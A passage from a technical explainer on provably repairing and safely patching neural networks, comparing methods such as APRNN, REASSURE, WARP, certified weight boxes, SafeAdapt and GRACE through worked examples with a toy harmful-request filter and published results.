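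The added conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so APRNN may miss a repair that requires a ReLU to switch. In return, the result is an ordinary network of the same size, and the method extends to whole polytopes (regions with flat sides, such as boxes). If the same ReLUs are on at every corner of a polytope, the network is linear throughout it, so a linear requirement that holds at the corners must also hold everywhere inside.

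Tao and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input x and three hidden nodes:

0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

The network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, but both outputs must be between −0.1 and 0.1. The repair changes the weight inside the first ReLU from −1 to −0.4 and the final constant from −0.5 to −0.2. The new outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, as required.

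The repair also raises the output by 0.3 for every x ≥ 0, although both faulty inputs were negative. The output stays the same only at x = −1. The specification allowed these changes. For a real safety component, the owner would need to add inputs or regions to preserve to the specification, and each addition makes it harder for the solver to find a repair.

According to Tao and colleagues, APRNN can repair large image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet-152, and properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They report better efficiency, scalability and generalisation than both PRDNN and Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE. Generalisation here means fixing similar faults outside the specification, which is different from preserving correct answers.

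PRoViT (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) repairs vision transformers by combining fine-tuning with a constraint solver. It works on the last layer, which avoids the problem of nonlinearity, but that layer may have few weights to adjust. In a two-class text classifier, a last layer with 768 inputs has only 1,536 weights, not counting biases. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRoViT's combination doesn't transfer to text, because the solver step destroys what the network learned about similar inputs during fine-tuning.

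### Confining the change to one region

REASSURE comes closest of these tools to proving the second promise. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network to the output. The patch is active in the linear region that contains the fault and fades to zero just outside it.

Suppose the faulty region is the input interval from 1 to 2, the output there can be as low as 0, and the specification requires at least 0.2. A suitable patch adds 0.2 throughout the interval. REASSURE multiplies this correction by a support function that equals 1 on the interval and falls to 0 over a distance of 1/γ on each side. With γ = 10, the patch has no effect on inputs below 0.9 or above 2.1.

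Fu and Li prove that, if γ is large enough:

- every linear region that doesn't touch A keeps exactly its old outputs
- every region that touches A and met the specification before still meets it.

The second guarantee allows outputs in the neighbouring regions to change as long as they still meet the specification, so it does not protect correct behaviour there that the specification does not mention. The theorem shows that a large enough γ exists, but Fu and Li leave finding a lower limit for it to future work. An owner who picks a value therefore needs to check separately that it is large enough.

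How local a repair is depends on the size of the linear regions. The two-feature filter has no ReLUs, so its entire square of possible requests is one region, and there are no requests outside it for the theorem to protect. A large network has the opposite problem, since the region around a known attack may be so small that a slight variation of the attack falls outside it.

The digit experiment shows how narrow the repairs can be. Fu and Li repaired a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 nodes to correct its errors on 100 test images. Test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, and because the test set has 10,000 images, those 100 corrections account for the entire rise. PRDNN fixed the same errors, but accuracy fell to 96.1%.

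REASSURE also did well on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at close range, but it failed to do so in 87 linear regions. REASSURE fixed all 87 in under three seconds, adding an average of 66 parameters for each. Fu and Li checked for side effects using the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right, which the original network met in 79 regions. After REASSURE's repair, the network still met the rule in all 79. PRDNN also preserved all 79 when it edited the first layer, but it broke the rule in 66% of them when it edited the last.

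For very large networks, a patch that takes the original input becomes too big, so Fu and Li attached the patch near the end of an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Each repair still added 500,000 parameters on average. With the patch there, the guarantee covers regions of internal values instead of regions of pictures, so a repair could affect two pictures that look very different if the network represents them similarly.

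### A text classifier with a remain set

Of these methods, WARP comes closest to repairing a request filter. Hsu and colleagues tested it on BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers that read text. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. The repairs targeted misclassified sentences that attackers had altered to fool classifiers. WARP edits the second-to-last layer, which has 768 × 768 weights, and restricts the change to a small set of directions.

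For each input, the gap is the score of the wanted label minus the highest score of any other label. Let β be the list of numbers that describes the change to the weights, and let a be the rate at which β changes the gap of a given input. WARP minimises

(ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·(sum of all shortfalls s),

subject to

- old gap + a·β + s ≥ 1 for each fault, with s ≥ 0
- old gap + a·β ≥ 0.3 for each input in the remain set.

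The constants ρ and λ set the relative penalties for changing the weights and for leaving a fault short of its target. The objective contains squared terms and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program that solvers can handle efficiently.

The term a·β is a first-order approximation, which treats each activation function as a straight line with its current slope. In the single-node example, it would predict an output of −0.5 for w = 0.25, although the real output is 0. PRDNN alters the network so that the approximation is exact, and APRNN restricts its changes to the region where it is already exact. WARP allows some error and corrects for it by repeatedly solving the program, updating the weights and recalculating the slopes until every fault has a real gap of at least 1.

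This stopping rule uses the actual network, so its result for the faults is reliable, but it does not check the remain set. The theorem about the remain set assumes that the approximation is accurate, so Hsu and colleagues measured the real gaps afterwards. In the review task, 2 of 800 inputs for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT fell short of the required gap of 0.3, though the classifiers still labelled all of them correctly. For an owner, the guarantee amounts to a passed test on those 800 inputs.

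The answers WARP preserves can also differ from the original model's. Before the repair, WARP can fine-tune the layer it will edit, together with the last layer, for up to 30 steps on eight extra examples, which makes the gaps respond more strongly to changes in the weights. In all four experiments WARP started from a fine-tuned version, and the labels in the remain set came from that version. The original DistilBERT disagreed with them on about 15 of the 800 reviews.

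The repair set has the same problem. The original DistilBERT had correctly classified about 6 of the 108 "faults" in the review task, so the fine-tuning introduced those faults and the repair then removed them. Hsu and colleagues disclose that they define their test sets by the fine-tuned weights. But the owner of a deployed filter needs to compare the final version with the one that users and attackers already face, which she could do by recording the deployed model's answers before any fine-tuning and using them as the remain set.

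WARP kept every label in the remain sets but introduced many errors outside them. Hsu and colleagues chose held-out inputs that the fine-tuned version classified correctly, so each later mistake on them is a negative flip relative to that version. In the review task, 8.6% of these inputs flipped for DistilBERT and 7.3% for BERT, compared with 16.2% and 13.8% in the sentence-pair task. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers also fixed every fault and kept more of the held-out answers correct in three of the four experiments.

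A larger remain set helps, as the results for DistilBERT on reviews show:

| Inputs in the remain set | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

The task has only two labels, so the 0.8% accuracy in the first row means that the repair reversed nearly every answer. This also explains the high score on new attacks. The fine-tuned version got 20.9% of them right, so reversing all its answers would give 79.1%. Some of the success against new attacks in the other rows may also come from overcorrection more than from better handling of the attacks.

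Enlarging the remain set from 800 to 2,400 examples halved the share of held-out answers that flipped, to 4.2%. That would probably still be far too many for a filter like Anthropic's, which flags very few exchanges. An owner with many stored examples should therefore put most of them in the remain set but hold some back, because the owner can measure how much else has changed only on examples the solver never saw.

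WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired input within which the label cannot change. The radius is the gap divided by 2L, where L bounds how fast the last two layers' scores can change. But the radius applies to the numbers entering the edited layer, and rewording a sentence can move those numbers a long way. For DistilBERT on reviews, the typical new attack was about 37 radii from the nearest repaired input, and only 5 of 1,207 attacks were within 20 radii. The certificate is valid but gives almost no protection against real rewordings.

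### The reported results together

In every row of this table, the method fixed all the listed faults.

| Method | Network | Faults fixed | Accuracy elsewhere: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal modification | Digit classifier, 150 hidden nodes | 25 images | 96.8% | 6.7% |
| REASSURE | Same | 25 images | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| PRDNN (first layer) | HCAS, about 3,000 parameters | 87 regions | 97.9% | 85.6% |
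| REASSURE | Same | 87 regions | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| PRDNN (last layer) | Image classifier, about 60 million parameters | 50 images | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| REASSURE (near the end) | Same | 50 images | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| WARP | DistilBERT, reviews; edits a layer of 590,000 weights | 108 sentences | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| WARP | DistilBERT, sentence pairs; same layer | 47 pairs | 99.2% | 83.8% |

Fu and Li, who developed REASSURE, reported the first six rows, and WARP's developers reported the last two. The accuracies come from different kinds of data, so only rows for the same network are directly comparable. Even so, the losses show that a repair can provably fix the listed faults and still do almost any amount of damage elsewhere. REASSURE has the smallest losses, probably because it is the only one of these methods that explicitly limits where the output can change.

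### What an independent comparison found

Developers of repair methods usually test them on networks and data they choose themselves. A December 2025 study by You and colleagues compared methods under the same conditions. They identified 36 methods and selected 16, mainly because they could not reproduce or adapt most of the others. The networks ranged from an 8-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer classifier of everyday photographs. The 16 methods included REASSURE, as well as 3M-DNN and VERE, which use verification to guide the repair. PRDNN and APRNN were among the 36 but were not selected.

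The study used separate images for repair and testing, which some earlier evaluations had not done. Besides accuracy and negative flips, it measured how often attackers could fool the repaired network with small changes to an image, whether the network treated groups of people differently, and how long the repair took.

REASSURE ran on only two of the five datasets, because You and colleagues' version needed networks with at least three fully connected layers in a row. On handwritten digits it took 13 seconds and caused negative flips on about 7 of 5,000 test images (0.14%). Fu and Li's theorem seems to rule out most such flips, so the patches may have been attached at a late layer, where the guarantee doesn't cover regions of images, or γ may have been too small. Attacks also succeeded about 10% more often, in relative terms, on the repaired network than on the original.

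3M-DNN splits a network into parts and uses a verifier to search for a minimal change to one of them. Its negative flip rate was zero on two datasets but 3.24% on a dataset of faces, where a standard measure of unequal treatment between racial groups also rose by 44%. You et al. suggest that the method concentrates its changes on samples from particular categories. The method ran out of memory on the largest network.

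VERE, by contrast, caused negative flips on only 0.06% of images in the one dataset where it could run, but it corrected only about 0.5% of the network's mistakes on new images. A method can fix every fault on its list and still correct few of these mistakes, because the new images were not on the list. A filter with the same problem would block the reported attacks but not many new ones.

Repairs corrected more than 5% of the mistakes on test images without reducing overall accuracy in only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and dataset. Ten of those 11 came from methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network. These methods offer no proofs, and on average they caused the most negative flips.

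You and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners explained why industry had not adopted these methods. The practitioners doubted the published results because each method was tested under its own conditions, and they worried that a repair would damage properties nobody had checked. The study's results support both concerns. As a partial remedy, You and colleagues ran the old and repaired networks together and combined their answers by voting or by confidence. In the example they describe in detail, this reduced negative flips, unequal treatment and successful attacks while keeping accuracy fairly high, but the owner would have to keep running both networks.

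## Certifying safe weights before a patch is written

An owner who expects to patch a component can often do most of the proving in advance. She finds a region of weights around the current ones and proves once that every setting in it preserves the behaviour she wants to protect. If a later patch takes the weights outside the region, a program moves them back inside. The proof doesn't depend on how the patch was produced, so it covers both fine-tuning and direct edits, and it holds even if an attacker has tampered with the new training data.

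Such a guarantee might satisfy regulators. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who proposed the method in this form, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration allows pre-planned updates to some medical models only if the maker can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

Patches may need to be confined even in a large network, where there are so many weights that a patch for one problem might seem unlikely to disturb another. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes the argument for expecting little disturbance precise. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, those directions stay the same throughout training, and fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, then any damage is very likely to be tiny. According to the paper, real fine-tuning systematically departs from this prediction.

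### Two definitions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first define safety for the procedure that produces updates, such as a fine-tuning program. Let θ be the current weights, D the new training data, and U(θ, D) the change that the procedure makes to the weights. The procedure is a δ-safe update mechanism if

E[φ(θ + U(θ, D), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D.

This is the bound on average loss φ described earlier, with the average taken over the old task, so leaving the weights unchanged satisfies it if they already meet the bound. The definition doesn't require good results on the new data D, because D could be nonsense.

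A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of weight space that contains θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Any procedure that always ends inside T is δ-safe. The single point θ is a valid domain but allows no patch, so the goal is to find the largest valid domain. An exact search over regions of every shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes, mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit.

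### Building the box

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Bound the outputs. For each stored example, the program pushes intervals through the network. The input is now a fixed number and the weights are intervals, the reverse of ordinary verification. After the first layer, the values passed along are intervals too. For example, a weight in [0.9, 1.1] times a value in [0.9, 1.1] gives a result in [0.81, 1.21].
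2. Find the worst case. The program takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, every setting in the box gets that example right. The share of such examples is a lower bound on accuracy throughout the box.
3. Enlarge the box. The program searches for limits that maximise

   size of the box + λ·(δ − bound on the average of φ).

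The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement. The program alternates between adjusting the limits and adjusting λ, which rises while the box breaks the requirement and falls while the box meets it with a margin. This is a primal-dual method. The search may stop at a box that slightly breaks the requirement, so the program computes the bound again for the finished box to issue the certificate. If a later patch pushes a weight past one of its limits, the program projects the patch by setting that weight to the limit. During fine-tuning it does this after every training step.

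Step 3 uses the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class instead of accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for the search. Step 4 uses ordinary accuracy, so the certificate is valid even if a poor search makes the box too small to be useful.

Computing the bounds takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The certificate must also allow for sampling error, because the stored examples are only a sample of the inputs that the average covers.

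### The box for the filter

Suppose the owner of the two-feature filter wants every later patch to keep flagging the harmful request A and passing the benign request B. She does not yet know about M, the harmful request that the filter misses. The weights start at (1, 1), and she first tries a square region where each weight can move by up to a.

A's score is lowest when both weights are at their lower limits, where it equals 0.2 − 1.2a, so a must be below 1/6 to keep A. When M is discovered, the highest score that weights in the square can give it is −0.2 + 0.8a. Catching M therefore needs a above 1/4, so no square that keeps A contains a patch that catches M.

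Such a patch exists at the weights (1, 1.3), but the region's shape excludes it. If the owner instead fixes w1 at 1 and lets w2 range from 1 to 1.4, every setting in the new region keeps A and B, and the region contains (1, 1.3).

| Region | Lowest score for A | Highest score for B | Highest score for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights move by up to 0.16 | 0.008 | −0.304 | −0.072, missed |
| Both weights move by up to 0.26 | −0.112, lost | −0.244 | 0.008 |
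| w1 moves by up to 0.11, w2 by up to 0.33 | 0.002 | −0.246 | 0.042 |
| w1 stays at 1, w2 ranges from 1 to 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.24 | 0.08 |

A's score depends three times as much on w1 as on w2, while M's depends seven times as much on w2 as on w1. A useful region therefore allows w2 to vary more than w1.

Whether a repair survives projection can depend on the region. The bad patch (0.6, 1.4) caught M but lost A. Projecting it onto the region in the last row returns w1 to 1 and leaves w2 at 1.4, which catches M and keeps A. Projecting it onto the first square gives (0.84, 1.16), which keeps A but misses M again. Because projection can undo the repair, the owner still has to test whether the projected patch fixes the fault. Most provable repair tools instead prove that the patch fixes the fault and leave the owner to measure how well it preserves earlier behaviour.

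Rounding the patch (1, 1.3) to (1, 1.25), which makes the filter miss M, has the same effect. The rounded weights remain inside the last region, so the certificate for A and B still holds without a new proof.

The certificate can also cover a whole set of requests. A is the lowest-scoring corner of the set with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.3, so each of the three regions that keep A flagged also keeps the whole set flagged. For a network with hidden layers, the owner would have to let the inputs and weights vary together, which would loosen the bounds.

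### Why a bigger box may be worse

A region's size is only a rough guide to its usefulness. The region in the last row of the table is a line segment with no area, so a search for the largest area would rank it below the square that permits no repair. A search that let the two weights vary by different amounts would do better here. The box centred on (1, 1) with the largest area is approximately the one in the third row, and it contains patches that catch M.

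But suppose the filter also uses a third feature, x3, whose value is 0 for A, B and M. No choice of w3 affects their scores, so the program could widen the range for w3 without limit, enlarging the box without making M any easier to catch. The box would also permit a patch that sets w3 to −2 and keeps the other weights in the region from the last row. The filter would then pass every request with x3 = 1, including attacks. A larger set of stored requests is less likely to have a feature that is always 0, but it may still lack a rare kind of attack.

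Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the first of these problems in their experiments. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for learning the next task appeared early. They suggest that the later growth went mostly to weights with little effect on the output. Their program therefore saves and certifies several boxes as the box grows. When a patch is needed, the program can use the box closest to the patch or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

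The owner can choose a better shape if she has some idea of what the next patch will need. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a small sample of expected future data, which they call a lookahead buffer. The program uses it to estimate which weights matter most for the next task, then gives those weights room to change and freezes others. For her filter, she might use attacks on similar filters. If those attacks resembled M, she could tell from them that w2 needs room to change.

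The test used handwritten digits, and the network had to learn new digits without forgetting old ones. Accuracy on the second pair of digits was 20% with an ordinary box. It was 73% with a lookahead buffer and 82.5% of the weights frozen. Without lookahead data, freezing the weights that mattered most for the old digits gave at most 39%. The lookahead result depends heavily on how many weights are frozen, and freezing 95% of them cut accuracy to 7% or less. It also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points at the best setting.

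An attacker has good reason to try something unlike the lookahead data. The guarantee for A and B would still hold, because it doesn't depend on those data, but the box might contain no patch that stops the new attack.

### One patch after another

After releasing the patch (1, 1.3), the owner will want to protect M as well. With w1 fixed at 1, the filter flags M only if w2 is above about 1.286. The next patch must lie in both the old region and the new one, so w2 can now range only from about 1.286 to 1.4.

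Suppose someone then reports that the filter blocks a benign request at (0.45, 0.45). The original filter passed this request, but the patch raised its score to 0.035. The request was not on the owner's list, so the certificate did not cover it. The certificate also prevents the correction, because with w1 at 1 the request passes only if w2 is at most about 1.222, which is outside the overlap.

If the owner has kept A, B and M, she can certify a new region around the current weights instead of using the overlap. For instance, she could fix w2 at 1.3 and let w1 range from 0.91 to 1. Every setting in this region handles A, B and M correctly, and at w1 = 0.91 the benign request scores −0.0055 and passes.

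Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer both options. If the old data are gone, their program intersects the regions for all the earlier tasks. This is easy to compute because the intersection of two boxes is another box, but the box can only get smaller as tasks are added. If the owner has stored some old data, the program can compute a new box around the current weights.

### Certified and measured accuracy

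Most experiments with this method come from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn. The standard test divides ten classes of images into five pairs and trains the network on one pair at a time. The test has three versions:

- The network knows which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between two classes.
- The network has to sort every image into one of two groups, such as odd and even digits.
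- The network has to choose among all the classes it has seen so far.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method called InterContiNet. After training the network on a task, the method starts with the widest box of allowed weights that fits inside the previous task's box, then shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the measured accuracy. In one test, the network correctly classified 95.3% of pictures from the first pair of clothing types. With a required share of 95%, the method guarantees that accuracy on this pair will never fall below about 90.5%.

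In another run, the required share was only 5%, so the guaranteed accuracy would be below 5%, but the measured accuracy on the first pair stayed above 90% throughout training. A weak certificate therefore leaves open the possibility that the network is forgetting a lot, but doesn't show that it is.

The next table shows the average accuracy over all five pairs after training and the share of each pair's original accuracy that Wołczyk and colleagues required InterContiNet to guarantee.

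| Images and version of the test | Required share | InterContiNet | Best method without a guarantee | Training on all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pair known | 90% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Digits, odd or even | 80% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Digits, all ten | 80% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, pair known | 10% | 72.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two groups | 10% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
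| CIFAR-10 photographs, all ten | 10% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 82.7% |

The third row shows that a strong guarantee can leave a network with low accuracy on other tasks. If the network learned the first pair almost perfectly and kept 80% of that accuracy, it can have averaged only about 31% on the other four pairs. For the photographs, the minimum accuracy that must be guaranteed is 10% or less, which is no better than guessing in any version of the test.

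Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the training images and may not carry over to new ones. InterContiNet also estimates the worst-case accuracy from the last few batches of training images, so the figure is approximate even for the training set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that the method is numerically unstable and that its boxes tend to collapse, leaving almost no room for learning.

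They ran the same kinds of test on their own method. Over 100 runs on digits, it was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, although every method became less accurate in the two harder versions as the number of pairs grew. In the version with all ten digits, it outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data, when the program could store up to 15,000 old images and recompute the box. For the photographs, they trained a larger network on the first pair and then changed only the classifier at its end. With two groups of photographs, their method was more accurate than the methods without guarantees, but its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy those methods reached.

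The extra computation is modest for a small network. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds with this method, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

### Hate speech

The test closest to a request filter used a hate-speech classifier. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, from five models, which they left unchanged throughout. They trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to classify comments from Jigsaw, a public collection, certified a box for that layer, and then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets.

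The updated classifiers had to meet a minimum balanced accuracy on Jigsaw, calculated as the average of their accuracy on hateful comments and on harmless ones. This measure suits a filter because a classifier that flags nothing scores only 50%, however rare hateful comments are. On the new datasets, the updated classifiers sometimes did slightly worse than a baseline without a guarantee and sometimes matched or beat it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the certified minimums as conservative but high enough to be useful. They got similar results when they updated a classifier of English reviews to handle other languages.

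These bounds avoid most of the looseness that affects deeper networks. With fixed embeddings and one linear layer, the worst case for each comment can be computed exactly, because each class's score depends on its own weights. But freezing the embeddings limits what a patch can fix. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so that its embedding nearly matches a harmless one's, no patch to the linear layer can separate the two.

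Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a model with a certified region, so that customers could fine-tune it within that region without losing its safety behaviour. The company could check compliance by comparing a customer's weights with the region's limits, but it could not force someone who has downloaded the weights to stay within them.

### Protecting every case instead of the average

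A certificate for average performance allows some regressions by design. With a minimum balanced accuracy of 75%, for example, a patched filter could let through half of the hateful comments as long as it passed all the harmless ones. Different patches in the same box could also miss different hateful comments, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the filter will still catch any particular one.

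The bound on the average can be too cautious as well. Suppose the owner of the two-feature filter would accept a mistake on A or B but not both. A square that lets both weights move by up to 0.7 is then safe, because no setting in it gets both requests wrong. The program would still reject it, because it finds A's worst score where both weights are 0.3 and B's worst score where both are 1.7, and counts two mistakes.

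In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the average with a guarantee for every listed case. They study agents that choose actions one at a time and learn from rewards. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead immediately to a forbidden state. The program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe. It then certifies a box of weights, meaning a range for each weight, such that an agent with any weights in the box prefers a safe action in every listed state.

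The search needs a smooth measure here too, and Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the agent assigns to safe actions. If a state has k safe actions, this total must exceed k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the agent's most probable action is safe. A lower total may not be enough. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61 but the unsafe action is the most probable.

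Anisimov and colleagues ran one test on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained the agent on one map, then on a second with the holes in different places, and tested it again on the first. They repeated each experiment ten times. One of the comparison methods was EWC, an established technique that penalises changes to important weights but sets no hard limit on those changes.

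| Method, on a 4 × 4 map | Dangerous states with a safe choice on the old map | Runs without a fall on the old map | Success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unrestricted fine-tuning preserved a safe choice in an average of 88% of the dangerous states, which might look acceptable on a test report, but the agent nearly always entered one of the others. A patched request filter could fail in the same way, because an attacker needs only one kind of request that the filter no longer catches.

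On an 8 × 8 map, SafeAdapt again made a safe choice in every dangerous state, compared with 49% for unrestricted fine-tuning and 79% for EWC. However, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new map fell to 88%, while the other two methods reached 100%. A safe agent can also fail at the old task. On the old 4 × 4 map, the SafeAdapt agent never fell but reached the goal in only 90% of runs.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of dangerous states, and on the agent always taking its most probable action. A small grid has few enough states to list, but nobody can list every harmful request. The owner of a filter could still use SafeAdapt's stricter rule on the requests she has stored. Every later patch inside the box would then keep the filter's answer to each stored request, but the guarantee would not cover other requests.

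### Deep networks leave less room

The networks in these tests were small, and the boxes become harder to use as networks get deeper. Suppose a network has one node per layer, and each node multiplies its input by a weight of 1 that can change by up to 10% in either direction. An input of 1 can become anything from 0.81 to 1.21 after two layers, and anything from 0.35 to 2.59 after ten. These bounds are exact, so a better verifier wouldn't narrow them. To keep the output above 0.81 with ten layers, the owner would have to limit each weight change to about 2%.

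Interval arithmetic also loosens the bounds, because it doesn't account for input or weight effects that cancel each other out. This affects weights in early layers most, since they usually influence the output along many paths and errors in their intervals grow through all the later layers.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a sufficiently deep network the program will leave the weights in the early layers almost no room to change, effectively freezing them, while the last layers stay more flexible. A patch could then change how the network combines the features it already detects, but could hardly teach it to detect new ones. Anisimov and colleagues mention tighter bounding methods, such as those in α,β-CROWN, which would require more computation.

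Some common components, such as batch normalisation, also make certification harder. Batch normalisation rescales the values in a layer using running averages that change during training. Wołczyk and colleagues could not bound averages that had not yet been computed, so they used networks without batch normalisation. They suggest freezing the averages after the first task as one possible solution.

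## Adding to a component without changing it

The owner can also leave the old weights unchanged and add something alongside them. For a filter of any depth, this is the only approach that guarantees preservation of earlier behaviour without analysing the network.

### A rule that can only flag more

The owner keeps the old filter f, writes a new rule r, and builds a combined filter g that flags a request whenever f or r flags it. The proof takes two lines:

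- If f flags x, then f or r flags x, so g flags x.
- If r doesn't flag x, then g flags x exactly when f does, so g(x) = f(x).

The first line is one-sided preservation for every possible input, and the second is a frame condition in which the repair region is the set of inputs that r flags. Both hold regardless of the size or design of f. Rounding cannot invalidate the proof if the owner runs the same file as before and f always gives the same answer to the same input.

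For the two-feature filter, the owner could add the rule "flag anything within 0.1 of M". The old filter still flags the harmful request A, and the rule catches M. The rule covers a disc that takes up about 3% of the square of possible requests, and decisions outside the disc cannot change. Changing the weights to (1, 1.3) also preserves every old flag, but it changes the decision for about 11.5% of the square.

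| Request | Old filter | Weights (1, 1.3) | Old filter plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, harmful | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| (0.05, 0.8), harmful | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| (0.45, 0.45), benign | Passed | Flagged | Passed |
| (0.15, 0.65), benign | Passed | Passed | Flagged |

The rule newly blocks the benign request in the last row because that request lies close to M. It also misses the harmful request in the second row, which is 0.11 from M. A wider radius would catch the harmful request but would probably block more benign ones.

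### Why false alarms add up

An added rule can never remove a false alarm. If fifty rules each block at most 0.1% of legitimate requests, together they can block up to 5% if no legitimate request triggers two rules, about 4.9% if the rules fire independently, and 0.1% if they all block the same requests. Anthropic's filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its live trial, so a 5% rate would be about a hundred times higher.

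The owner can't safely delete old rules to bring the total down, because deleting a rule lets through everything that only that rule caught. Replacing all fifty with a retrained filter would lose the proof. As long as she relies on this guarantee, she can only make the filter stricter.

An exception has the opposite effect. Suppose the old filter wrongly flags a benign request at (0.85, 0.25), and the owner tells the system to pass anything within 0.1 of it. The exception can never block a request that used to pass, but A is only 0.07 away, so the system now misses A.

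A combination of rules and exceptions that preserved every flag and every pass would be equivalent to the old filter and still miss M. An owner who needs both a rule and an exception can guarantee only that behaviour stays the same on inputs that neither covers. She also has to decide which takes precedence where the two overlap. If the exception applies only to the old filter's flags, it cannot cancel the new rule.

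### Storing the right answers

An aircraft collision-avoidance network chooses one of five advisories, so an added part has to override that choice instead of adding a flag. Such corrections are needed because the networks are least accurate in states that require a manoeuvre, where advice matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that ACAS Xu networks match the original lookup table in only about 57% to 70% of these states.

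In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct such errors with a second, much smaller table. They ran each trained HCAS and VerticalCAS (VCAS) network on every grid point of the original table and stored the right advisory in the smaller table wherever the network was wrong. The system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

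The HCAS networks were right at 99.65% of grid points on average, and the whole system takes up less than 5 MiB. The VCAS networks were right at 97.77%, but VCAS has about 36 million grid points, so the corrections take up 221 MiB. Both systems match the original tables at every grid point. The guarantee is weaker between grid points, because the systems use the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate.

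If the owner changes one stored advisory, the output can change only for situations that round to that grid point. She can also retrain the network, as long as she repeats the check and rebuilds the store. Running VCAS on every grid point would take about half an hour at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation. This approach requires a table with the right answer for every point, which nobody has for harmful requests.

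### Patches that act only near a stored example

A language model rarely receives exactly the same input twice, so a stored correction has to cover similar inputs too. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the list of activations that entered the layer when the model made the mistake.
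- The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which GRACE trains until the model gives the right answer.
- The deferral radius is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the activations are within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise, the layer runs as before. An input outside every radius therefore gets exactly the old answer. REASSURE's patch networks offer a similar guarantee, but around a linear region instead of a stored example.

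Which inputs fall inside a radius depends on the activations, and so on what the old model learned to treat as similar. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 381 corrections to a classifier of US Supreme Court documents. The classifier's accuracy on documents from the original test set fell from 99% to 81%, although GRACE didn't change any weights. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 52%. On a question-answering model, 1,000 corrections with GRACE lowered the score on the original task only from 0.72 to 0.69.

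Activations often reflect wording more than meaning. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give the example of a correction to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", which is often closer to the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In their samples, an irrelevant prompt with similar words was closer than a paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b. In those cases, no radius around the corrected prompt can include the paraphrase and exclude the irrelevant prompt.

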